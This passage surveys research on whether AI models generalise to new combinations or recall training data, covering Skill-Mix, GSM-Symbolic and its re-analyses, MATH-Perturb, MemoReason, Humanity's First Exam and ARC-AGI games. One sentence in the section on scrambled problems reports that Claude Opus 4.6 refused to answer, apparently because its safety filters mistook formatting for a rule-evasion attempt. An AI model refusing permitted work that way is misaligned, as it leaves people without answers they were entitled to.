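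Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that variety matters more than volume in vision too. They varied the amount of data separately from the number of combinations it covered, and only better coverage improved generalisation. Better coverage also pushed networks towards representations in which each concept contributes separately, much like the factored representations described earlier. The vision models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

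A small share of the cases can still give good coverage. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) used a family of 64 robot tasks. If a task has three parts with four options each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks, but 16 are enough to include every pair of options from different parts. One way to choose the 16 is to number each part's options from 0 to 3, take every combination of the first two parts, and set the third to their sum, subtracting 4 if the sum is above 3. A robot policy trained on a quarter of the tasks, chosen to cover the pairs, succeeded in 78.2% of attempts on combinations it had not practised, compared with 78.6% overall for a policy trained on all 64 tasks.

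A larger network may not make up for missing combinations. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studied networks that combine two facts by matching patterns in their training data. It found that how much training data they needed depended mainly on the data itself, and much less on the network's size or design.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to reports of success. They trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters, then tested them on new sequences of the same functions. Some transformers output only the final string, while others output the result of each step.

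When the functions were ordinary operations, such as sorting the letters or picking the most frequent one, the answer-only models often did well. But many different sequences of these operations have the same effect. For example, sorting the letters and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as picking it first and then sorting. A model can therefore get an unseen sequence right because it has learned an equivalent one. When Pruthi and colleagues made sure that no test sequence matched the output of a training sequence on even a small share of inputs, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

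Other functions replaced each letter with another according to a random table. No two sequences of these functions had the same effect, and the answer-only models got every new sequence wrong, even those with just two functions. The models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect, because writing down each intermediate string turns an unfamiliar combination into a series of familiar tasks. But these models also did worse when a function appeared in a position where it had rarely been in training.

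These results seem to conflict with those of Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks also gave only final answers. The difference is probably in how the parts combine. Redhardt and colleagues' modules add together, so a network can compute them at the same time. In a sequence of functions, each one needs the output of the one before it, so a network that has to do everything internally may need to have learned the same function in several layers.

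Larger networks have this problem too. Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the output of short computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs that did the same tasks as the test programs, but only slightly otherwise.

### Six skills in five sentences

It is hard to know which combinations are new to a large language model trained on most of the public internet. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by drawing from so many combinations that the training data could not have included them all. It lists 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test, $k$ skills and one topic are picked at random, and the model has to use all the skills in a text on that topic of at most $k - 1$ sentences,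 so at least one sentence has to show two skills at once.

For example, GPT-4 was asked to write about duelling using a metaphor, a self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is true of most members of a group). It wrote about a boastful duellist who says victory is as certain as the fall of a dropped object and blames any defeat on uneven ground. The first version was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 fixed this when asked to check it. Yu and colleagues took the four-skill test themselves and averaged more than seven minutes per question.

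The table gives the share of combinations for which a model earned full marks in at least one of three attempts, with GPT-4 grading. The strictest version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill the text mentions by name.

| Skills to combine | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4, strictest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 0% | 52% | 48% |
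| 5 | not tested | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | not tested | 29% | 8% |

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have seen. Let $p_s$ be the average frequency of a skill in the training data, $p_t$ that of a topic, and $N$ the number of sentences. If skills occur independently, the average combination appears

$$p_s^k\, p_t\, N$$

times. They put $p_s$ at 1.44% at most, $p_t$ at 0.22% and $N$ at 50 billion. For five skills this gives about 0.07, so the data could have included at most 7% of the combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least two fifths of its successes must have been new combinations. For six skills the formula gives 0.1%, against a success rate of 8%, so nearly all of them were new. For four skills it gives 4.7, which means that the average combination could have appeared several times and the argument shows nothing.

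The result for five skills is fragile. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and some kinds of writing, such as political speeches, may use many rhetorical devices together. If combinations of five were 1.8 times as common as the formula assumes, the argument would fail. GPT-4's training data are also secret, so the estimates rely on RedPajama, a public collection. If GPT-4 had trained on a trillion sentences, the figure for five skills would rise above 1.

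Both objections weaken the result for six skills much less. Combinations of six would have to be about 80 times as common as assumed to overturn the result, and even with a trillion sentences the data could have included only 2% of them. But the 8% success rate is based on only two or three successes, because the team tested 100 random combinations and only about 32 on average would remain after excluding those with a common skill.

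GPT-4 also graded its own answers. Yu and colleagues noticed that models tend to give higher marks to models from their own family. But when LLaMA-2 did the grading, GPT-4 still got full marks on 27% of the six-skill combinations in the ordinary version of the test, so self-marking is unlikely to explain the score.

The argument shows only that the combination as a whole was new. By the same formula, any two skills would appear together with a given topic about 23,000 times, so GPT-4 could have joined familiar pairs into an unfamiliar set of six. That would still count as compositional generalisation, just as a sentence made entirely of familiar phrases can be new.

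Smaller models can learn to combine skills from examples. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on about 14,000 texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The training texts combined only literary and rhetorical skills, while the test combined others, such as logic and everyday physics. The rate of full marks on three-skill combinations rose from 4% to 37%. The test skills had appeared one at a time in the training texts, but training on single-skill texts alone raised the rate only to 5%, so the improvement came from practice at combining skills. Larger combinations remained difficult, with full marks on 9% of four-skill tests and 2% of five-skill tests.

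Researchers still use Skill-Mix. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), for instance, applies it to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with GPT-5 as the grader. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) offers a related test for stronger models, comparing how well a model uses a skill by itself and within a long task that also needs other skills. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only a few percentage points in the long tasks, while smaller models lost more. No counting argument shows that the combinations in this test are new, but the results suggest that the leading models now lose little accuracy when they combine skills.

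### A puzzle solver that cannot leave a solved puzzle alone

The 15 puzzle is a small domain in which we can watch a network both generalise and fail. Fifteen numbered tiles sit in a four-by-four frame with one empty square, and the player slides them until they are in order. The puzzle has 16!/2 = 10,461,394,944,000 solvable arrangements.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small transformer only on solutions to this puzzle. Each solution was a line of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. A conventional program produced the training data by solving a million random boards, about one in ten million of all possible boards.

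The network solved 99.9% of random boards. In a test on 3,000 boards not in the training data, it made the same moves as the conventional program on 2,996. It found a different solution to two others and failed on the last two. Memorisation cannot explain this, so the network must have learned a method that works on nearly all random boards.

Bhatia then gave the network a board one move from the solution. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on an already solved board, where it only had to write the full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. Readers can replay these attempts on Bhatia's page.

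Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would be unlikely to include even one. The network's training therefore included almost no easy starting boards.

Yet every training solution passes through a board that is one move from the end. The network had therefore produced the last move a million times in training, but always after a long series of earlier moves. It had never had to produce that move, or the full stop, straight after reading the starting board. A person would see the same puzzle in both situations, but the network receives very different strings of symbols.

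Adding more random boards would be a very inefficient remedy. Only three boards are solved or one move from solved, so one of them would turn up about once in every 3.5 trillion random boards. A programmer who knew about the problem could add all three by hand.

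## Do language models solve changed problems or recall old ones?

Bhatia knew exactly which boards the 15-puzzle network had trained on, but researchers rarely know exactly what a large language model has trained on. Developers train such models on much of the public internet, which includes the questions and answers of many public tests. Researchers call this overlap benchmark leakage or contamination. A model may score high on a leaked test by solving the problems or by recalling the answers.

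GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all of them public. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A model that can store hundreds of gigabytes could easily hold them all.

Test designers can guard against memorisation by keeping some questions secret. Scale Labs does this for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and uses the secret questions to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. Skill-Mix instead used more combinations of skills than the training data could have contained. Researchers can also rewrite known problems and compare a model's scores on the old and new versions.

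### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They set rules to keep the problems sensible, such as making the numbers divide evenly when the answer had to be whole. Filling in each template 50 times gave them 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and having it reason step by step.

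They also made some problems harder. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents after that. The hardest version lowers the rate again after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill above $10. Another set of problems contained an extra clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

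| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered the small models' scores by several points, but GPT-4o's score barely fell and o1-mini's rose. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the scores on the 50 new sets, as one would expect if some of the original problems had leaked into the training data.

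Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested more broadly that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. The column for two more conditions supports this only weakly, because those problems are harder. Their main evidence comes from the other two changes, and other researchers have since challenged both.

### Was there a drop at all?

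Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that several of the reported effects were not statistically significant. The disagreement is easiest to see with one model. Phi-3-mini scored 85.0% on the 100 original problems and averaged 80.7% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points between sets. If 85.0% is an exact figure, the gap of 4.3 points is enormous, because the average of 50 such sets is uncertain by only about $2.9/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.4$ points. Mirzadeh and colleagues' test made this assumption. But 85.0% is itself the result of a single set of 100 questions. If we treat each answer as the toss of a biased coin, that score is uncertain by about

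$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points},$$

and a gap of 4.3 points is unremarkable.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumption that answering a problem is like tossing a coin. They argue that someone who really understands a problem will still solve it when the name Sophie is changed to Maria, and someone who doesn't will fail both versions. An ideal reasoner's score should therefore hardly vary between sets that differ only in names. But Gemma2-9B failed renamed versions of problems it had solved.

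That is good evidence that Gemma2-9B isn't an ideal reasoner, but neither are people. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people's results would vary very little on such simple problems, but they did not test people. A model that sometimes fails when a name changes has not necessarily memorised the original problem, because it might fail just as often on problems it has never seen.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the open models with a method that allows some problems to be harder than others. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer, they fitted

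$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bV + u_i,$$

where $V$ is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a rewritten one, and $u_i$ is the difficulty of template $i$. The question is whether $b$ differs from zero by more than chance would explain. It did for eight of the 20 models, before any correction for running 20 tests.

They then looked at the size of the numbers, which the templates had made larger on average. For each problem, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers, so a problem containing 44 and 58 scores 3.4 and one containing 440 and 580 scores 5.4. When they included this score in the equation, the difference between old and new problems was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

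Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic errors were unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, because the models calculate almost perfectly with numbers in this range. In Gemma2-9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were right on the original problems and 98.3% on the rewritten ones. But over four calculations, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 4.3% to 6.6%, which would account for about two of the eight points the model lost.

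The eight models also failed in different ways. Długosz and colleagues rephrased the worked examples and, separately, asked for a short computer program instead of a written solution. Phi-2's drop disappeared when a program did the arithmetic, so its method was probably sound. Gemma-2B's disappeared when it had to list the known quantities first, which suggests it had been losing track of what each number referred to. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

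So two of the 20 models in the re-test fairly clearly relied on familiar material. The others may have too, but a small drop is hard to detect with only 100 original problems. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. Długosz and colleagues also left out the problems with irrelevant clauses, which had produced by far the largest drops.

### Five smaller kiwis

In the best-known of those problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

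Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models had learned to turn every statement into an operation, because the problems in their training data contained only information needed for the solution. But a reader might also expect the small kiwis to matter, since many pupils have learned that school problems don't contain unnecessary numbers.

A replication in March 2026 was meant to separate these explanations. Apple had not released the problems to which it had added irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 of the template problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. A typical clause that passed is about unpaid leave in a month the question does not ask about. One that failed is that three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change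 the total.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study when all the clauses were included. With only the 117, accuracy fell by between zero and two points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. Progress since the 2024 study cannot explain the difference, because that study also tested GPT-4o. Most of GPT-4o's original drop probably came from clauses that a reasonable solver might have used.

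The replication has several weaknesses. Its machine-written clauses may differ from Apple's. With 117 questions and an accuracy near 95%, chance alone moves a score by about two points, so the test could easily miss a small real drop. Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the drops were indistinguishable from zero whichever model's audit was used.

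More seriously, the filter may remove exactly the clauses that test the ability in question. If a clause leads language models to a wrong calculation, a language model is also likely to classify it as relevant, a problem that human auditors would avoid.

Some of the original mistakes are also hard to defend as reasonable readings of the problem. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at the listed prices, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. O1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 also didn't improve when Mirzadeh and colleagues showed them eight solved problems beforehand in which the right step was to ignore the extra clause. Ambiguity therefore doesn't explain all the mistakes, at least for the small models of 2024.

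### When the old method no longer works

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it, so a model could do well by memorising methods instead of answers. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests for this by comparing two kinds of edit, "simple" and "hard" perturbations.

Suppose the original problem asks for the smallest value of $x^2 - 6x + 10$. Completing the square gives $(x-3)^2 + 1$, so the answer is 1, at $x = 3$. Changing the expression to $x^2 - 8x + 20$ is a simple perturbation, because the same steps give 4. Adding to the original problem the condition that $x$ must be at least 5 is a hard perturbation. It changes only a few characters, but the old method still gives 1, at $x = 3$, which is no longer allowed, while the right answer is now 5.

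The benchmark has 279 problems of each kind, all based on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. o1-mini's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points on the hard versions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's fell by 12.9. Some wrong solutions used a familiar method with no check that it still applied.

These drops combine the effect of changing a problem with the effect of making it harder, since the hard versions usually need more advanced skills. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that such edits add complexity. Models misapplied the old method more often when the prompt included the original problem as an example. This is a better sign that they reuse familiar methods where they don't fit, because the example cues the old method without making the new problem harder.

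Both models are now old. AI systems have since proved previously unproved theorems, so the best ones must have more than a stock of memorised methods. Smaller models still have trouble when an edit makes the old solution invalid. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, studied this for a competition in which entrants predict whether a model that solves a problem will still answer correctly after the problem is changed. The changes include rewording, new names, typing errors, distractions, and an extra premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, in which case the right response is that no solution exists.

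A model counts as fragile on a problem if any one kind of change lowers its accuracy by at least 25 points. In tests of eight systems on only seven olympiad problems, the contradictory premise caused a drop this large in 43% of cases, while surface changes did so in 10% or less. Surface changes mattered more on the MATH collection, where moving a problem to another domain lowered an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy by at least 25 points on 86% of the problems it had solved.

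Another test used 164 contradictory versions of problems from a school competition, all checked by people. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. It may have recalled that answer, or it may have solved the problem in the usual way without noticing the extra premise. Qwen3.5-4B, another small model, was somewhat less likely to notice a contradiction when the problem's text was more predictable to it. This suggests familiarity plays a part, although problem length explains some of the link.

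The fragility also seems to depend more on the problem than on the model. In all 20 cases where two of the four small models had a result on the same competition problem, either both were robust or both were fragile. If the models had each memorised different problems, they should have disagreed more often. But they may have trained on much of the same text, so their agreement does not rule out memorisation.

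### Problems written backwards

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed only how a problem looks on the page, which avoided the difficulties with numbers and ambiguous clauses. They altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American school competition, in 13 ways. Some versions reverse the order of the words, or of the letters within each word. One puts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others wind the text through a grid, or alternate it with the text of a second problem, word by word or letter by letter.

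A program can undo every change exactly, and a person could do it with pen and paper. For every change except "not not", which needs no explanation, the prompt includes the rule in plain English and an instruction to restore the text before solving the problem. The numbers, the logic and the answer stay the same.

Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules. The five open models lost up to 54%, and some got nothing right under certain changes.

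The loss depended greatly on the layout. When the lines of text ran alternately left to right and right to left, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B, an open model, scored 16%. When the same text ran up and down the columns, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen to about 1%. Writing text vertically breaks the familiar tokens into single characters, which the model has to reassemble. The models may therefore have failed to read problems they could have solved. The limit on response length may also have lowered the scores, because restoring the text uses up some of the allowed length and unfinished answers counted as wrong.

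The high scores also do not show whether the models solved the problems or recalled the answers. Once a model has restored the original text of a published problem, it could recall the published answer. The results do show that the strongest models of early 2026 could cope with very strange formatting.

To find out whether reading was the only difficulty, the team also gave models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last one. Every open model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. In their middle and later layers, the models the team could examine still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention (the weight a transformer puts on earlier tokens) to the previous problems while working on the last one. This may explain the lower accuracy, but the team did not test that by removing this attention inside the model.

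### Real facts and invented ones

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prior knowledge of the facts in a text helps models to reason about it when they are given the text. A model may already know the dates, people and places in a passage about the Apollo programme, whereas a mathematics problem contains little that it could know in advance apart from the answer.

Researchers took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article, with invented names, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version consistent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. The questions and the reasoning they required stayed the same.

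All nine models did worse on the invented versions when the question needed reasoning and changing the facts also changed the answer, with average drops of between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, so its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, a factor of about 1.8.

Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about the invented article matched the right answers about the real one. Such matches should have been common if the models had been answering from memory. The small DeepSeek model described at the start, by contrast, often gave the old answer when it could not write out its reasoning.

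So familiar facts help, but they don't usually supply the answer directly. A model might use facts learned in training to check a result, or it might keep track of familiar names more easily than invented ones. Tighidet and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. When they varied the share of facts they replaced with invented ones, accuracy fell as that share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. A mixture of real and invented facts can contradict what the model learned in training, which seems to cause errors beyond those due to unfamiliar facts.

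More reasoning did not remove the gap. The version of OLMo-3-7B that writes out its reasoning first scored 15.0 points higher than the version that doesn't on the real articles and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones, so it was slightly more dependent on familiarity. GPT-OSS-20B, which has three settings for how long it reasons, showed a gap of 3 to 4 points at every setting.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

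A model that solves one version of a problem and fails another may be sensitive to the wording, or it may make occasional mistakes regardless of wording. Trying each version only once is not enough to show which.

Let $p_v$ be the probability that a model answers version $v$ correctly, and $\bar p$ its average over all versions. The total variation in its results on single attempts is then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{mean}\left[p_v(1-p_v)\right] + \text{variance}(p_v).$$

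The mean on the right measures random inconsistency, and the variance measures sensitivity to the version. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of success on each of ten versions, while another always solves nine of them and always fails the tenth. Both average 90%, so both have a total of 0.09, which comes entirely from inconsistency in the first model and entirely from sensitivity in the second. Repeating a question in the same words distinguishes them. In four attempts at any version, the first model will get all four right about 66% of the time. The second will always get all four right on nine versions and none right on the tenth.

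Most of the models in *GSM-Symbolic* always chose the most likely next token, so they would have given the same answer to the same text every time. Their different results on different versions of a problem therefore come from changes in the text rather than random sampling. These results do not necessarily mean that a particular name or number would also make other problems harder, because a model that can barely solve a problem may fail after almost any change.

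*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes both repeated attempts at its questions and changed versions of them. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on November 24. It has 544 elementary questions, many of them about pictures. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

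The team tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. But when a family of questions counted only if the model consistently solved every version, the five models' average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the five, at 92.4%, and the lowest score among the 12 models the paper highlights was 18.6%.

Some drop is inevitable, because a stricter test gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Four attempts at each of four questions would make 16 answers per family. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each answer, it would get all 16 right in only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the families. A score of 85.8% would then mean that the errors come mostly from certain questions. The top five models also had a perfect score when one success in several attempts was enough, so they could answer the questions they missed, but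 not reliably.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, since a model that has misread a picture gains little from reasoning longer about the misreading. These results fit the weaknesses in recognising shapes and judging positions described earlier.

The percentages do not measure how often these models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues started with kinds of mistake that people had shared on social media and looked for questions where a failure would seem absurd. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam is therefore useful for measuring progress on these weak points. They published only about a fifth of the questions to protect the exam from leakage.

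## Can the newest models handle environments they have never seen?

Rewriting a published problem always leaves some doubt about what a model has memorised. A cleaner test uses unpublished tasks, each with its own rule. François Chollet made the best-known collection of such tasks, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to learn the rule from these few pairs and apply it to a new grid.

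Language models were very bad at this for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Specialised systems did better, but *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced a harder set of puzzles, reports that the best score stayed around 34% while developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, so the format was familiar, but the test puzzles used rules it had not seen.

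Systems also soon solved most of the harder set, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition and the best solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. The organisers released the next year's results on December 4, 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner solved 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, all with systems that run offline. The leading commercial models score at a similar level, with GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in ARC Prize's own list, *Results*.

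### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, had by then moved on to games. It launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. At each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of allowed actions, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions, watch what changes, guess what would complete the level and plan how to do it.

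The score depends on how many actions the program takes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games first, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100% requires completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. A program that solves a level by trying everything therefore scores badly.

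This baseline is more demanding than it sounds, because it leaves out people who never finished a level, and half of those who did finish needed at least that many actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

At launch, the best verified score by a leading model was 0.51%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Commentators found the contrast remarkable, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score scandalous.

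OpenAI examined the model's attempts and attributed much of its difficulty to the harness, the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most the 42 latest screens.

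OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the model's reasoning, and when the record grew too long, the model summarised it instead of losing the oldest part. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports a score only for the two changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorthand

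GPT-6 Astra came out in September. ARC Prize tested it on non-public games using two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the provider adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long records, much like OpenAI's harness in July.

Astra also played efficiently. In a run with the adapter at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. It now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person.

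The notes give some idea of how Astra did this. In one game, coloured mechanisms grow, shrink and turn when the player clicks on controls. Astra numbered the colours and wrote ordered lists of changes to the mechanisms, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for colours 8 and 10. It also listed the controls, where "rotate=(49,18)" means that clicking at those coordinates turns something. In another game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction the player faced.

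These notes are a form of compression. A raw screen has 4,096 cells, each in one of 16 colours, so it takes 4,096 × 4 = 16,384 bits. The note about turn 5 takes about 300 bits as plain text and keeps what matters for the next move. Training had fixed what the cat detector and the Pong agents would discard, but Astra chose what to discard during play, to suit a game it had just encountered.

With a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and one for the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats these results separately because the people in its tests had no such tools.

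### Adapting without retraining

A network's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use, and one might think that this also fixes what it can represent. But the output depends on everything the network reads, including its own notes. If $x_t$ is the screen at step $t$, $c_t$ the notes so far and $a_t$ the action, the network with parameters $\theta$ computes

$$(a_t, c_{t+1}) = f_\theta(x_t, c_t).$$

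The model's parameters never change, but it can respond differently to the same screen once it has written in its notes what a red square does. The Atari agents described earlier could not keep notes, so what they encountered in an altered game could not change how they played it the next time.

Test-time training goes further and changes the parameters for the task at hand. A puzzle comes with solved examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and the system trains on them before it answers:

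$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L\left(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the size of the step. After many such steps, the system applies the new parameters to the unsolved grid. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer that starts from random parameters and trains for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It trains on the solved examples from all the puzzles at once, including the ones in the test, and each puzzle has its own list of adjustable numbers so that the network can tell the rules apart. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1, far more than GPT-4o, which had read much of the internet. It managed only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

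A smaller model can also do well by keeping notes, without training on the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it can read later. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, ten times GPT-5.6 Sol's official score in July, though on a different set of games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

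Some evidence also comes from outside the ARC tests. EBR-bench measures whether a model gets better at a board game over ten plays. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially.

All this weakens the claim that a representation fixed in training sets the limit on what a system can handle. A cow classifier that kept only the background could never recover the animal's shape, but a model that keeps the original input in its record can go back and look for something different. It still uses the same network to look, so it cannot record a detail that the network cannot pick out. ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids this problem by supplying each screen as text, cell by cell, but the problem remains with ordinary pictures, as in Humanity's First Exam.

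The games also pause until the player acts, so a model can think for any length of time before each action, whereas a robot arm about to drop a bottle has little time to react.

### How much does the harness do?

Models from more than one company show the gap between the two harnesses. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those Faisal gives for the December results. Claude Fable 5.2's second score comes from the organisers' list, which does not name the harness. That score must come from a different setting, because the model's standard score is lower.

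| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

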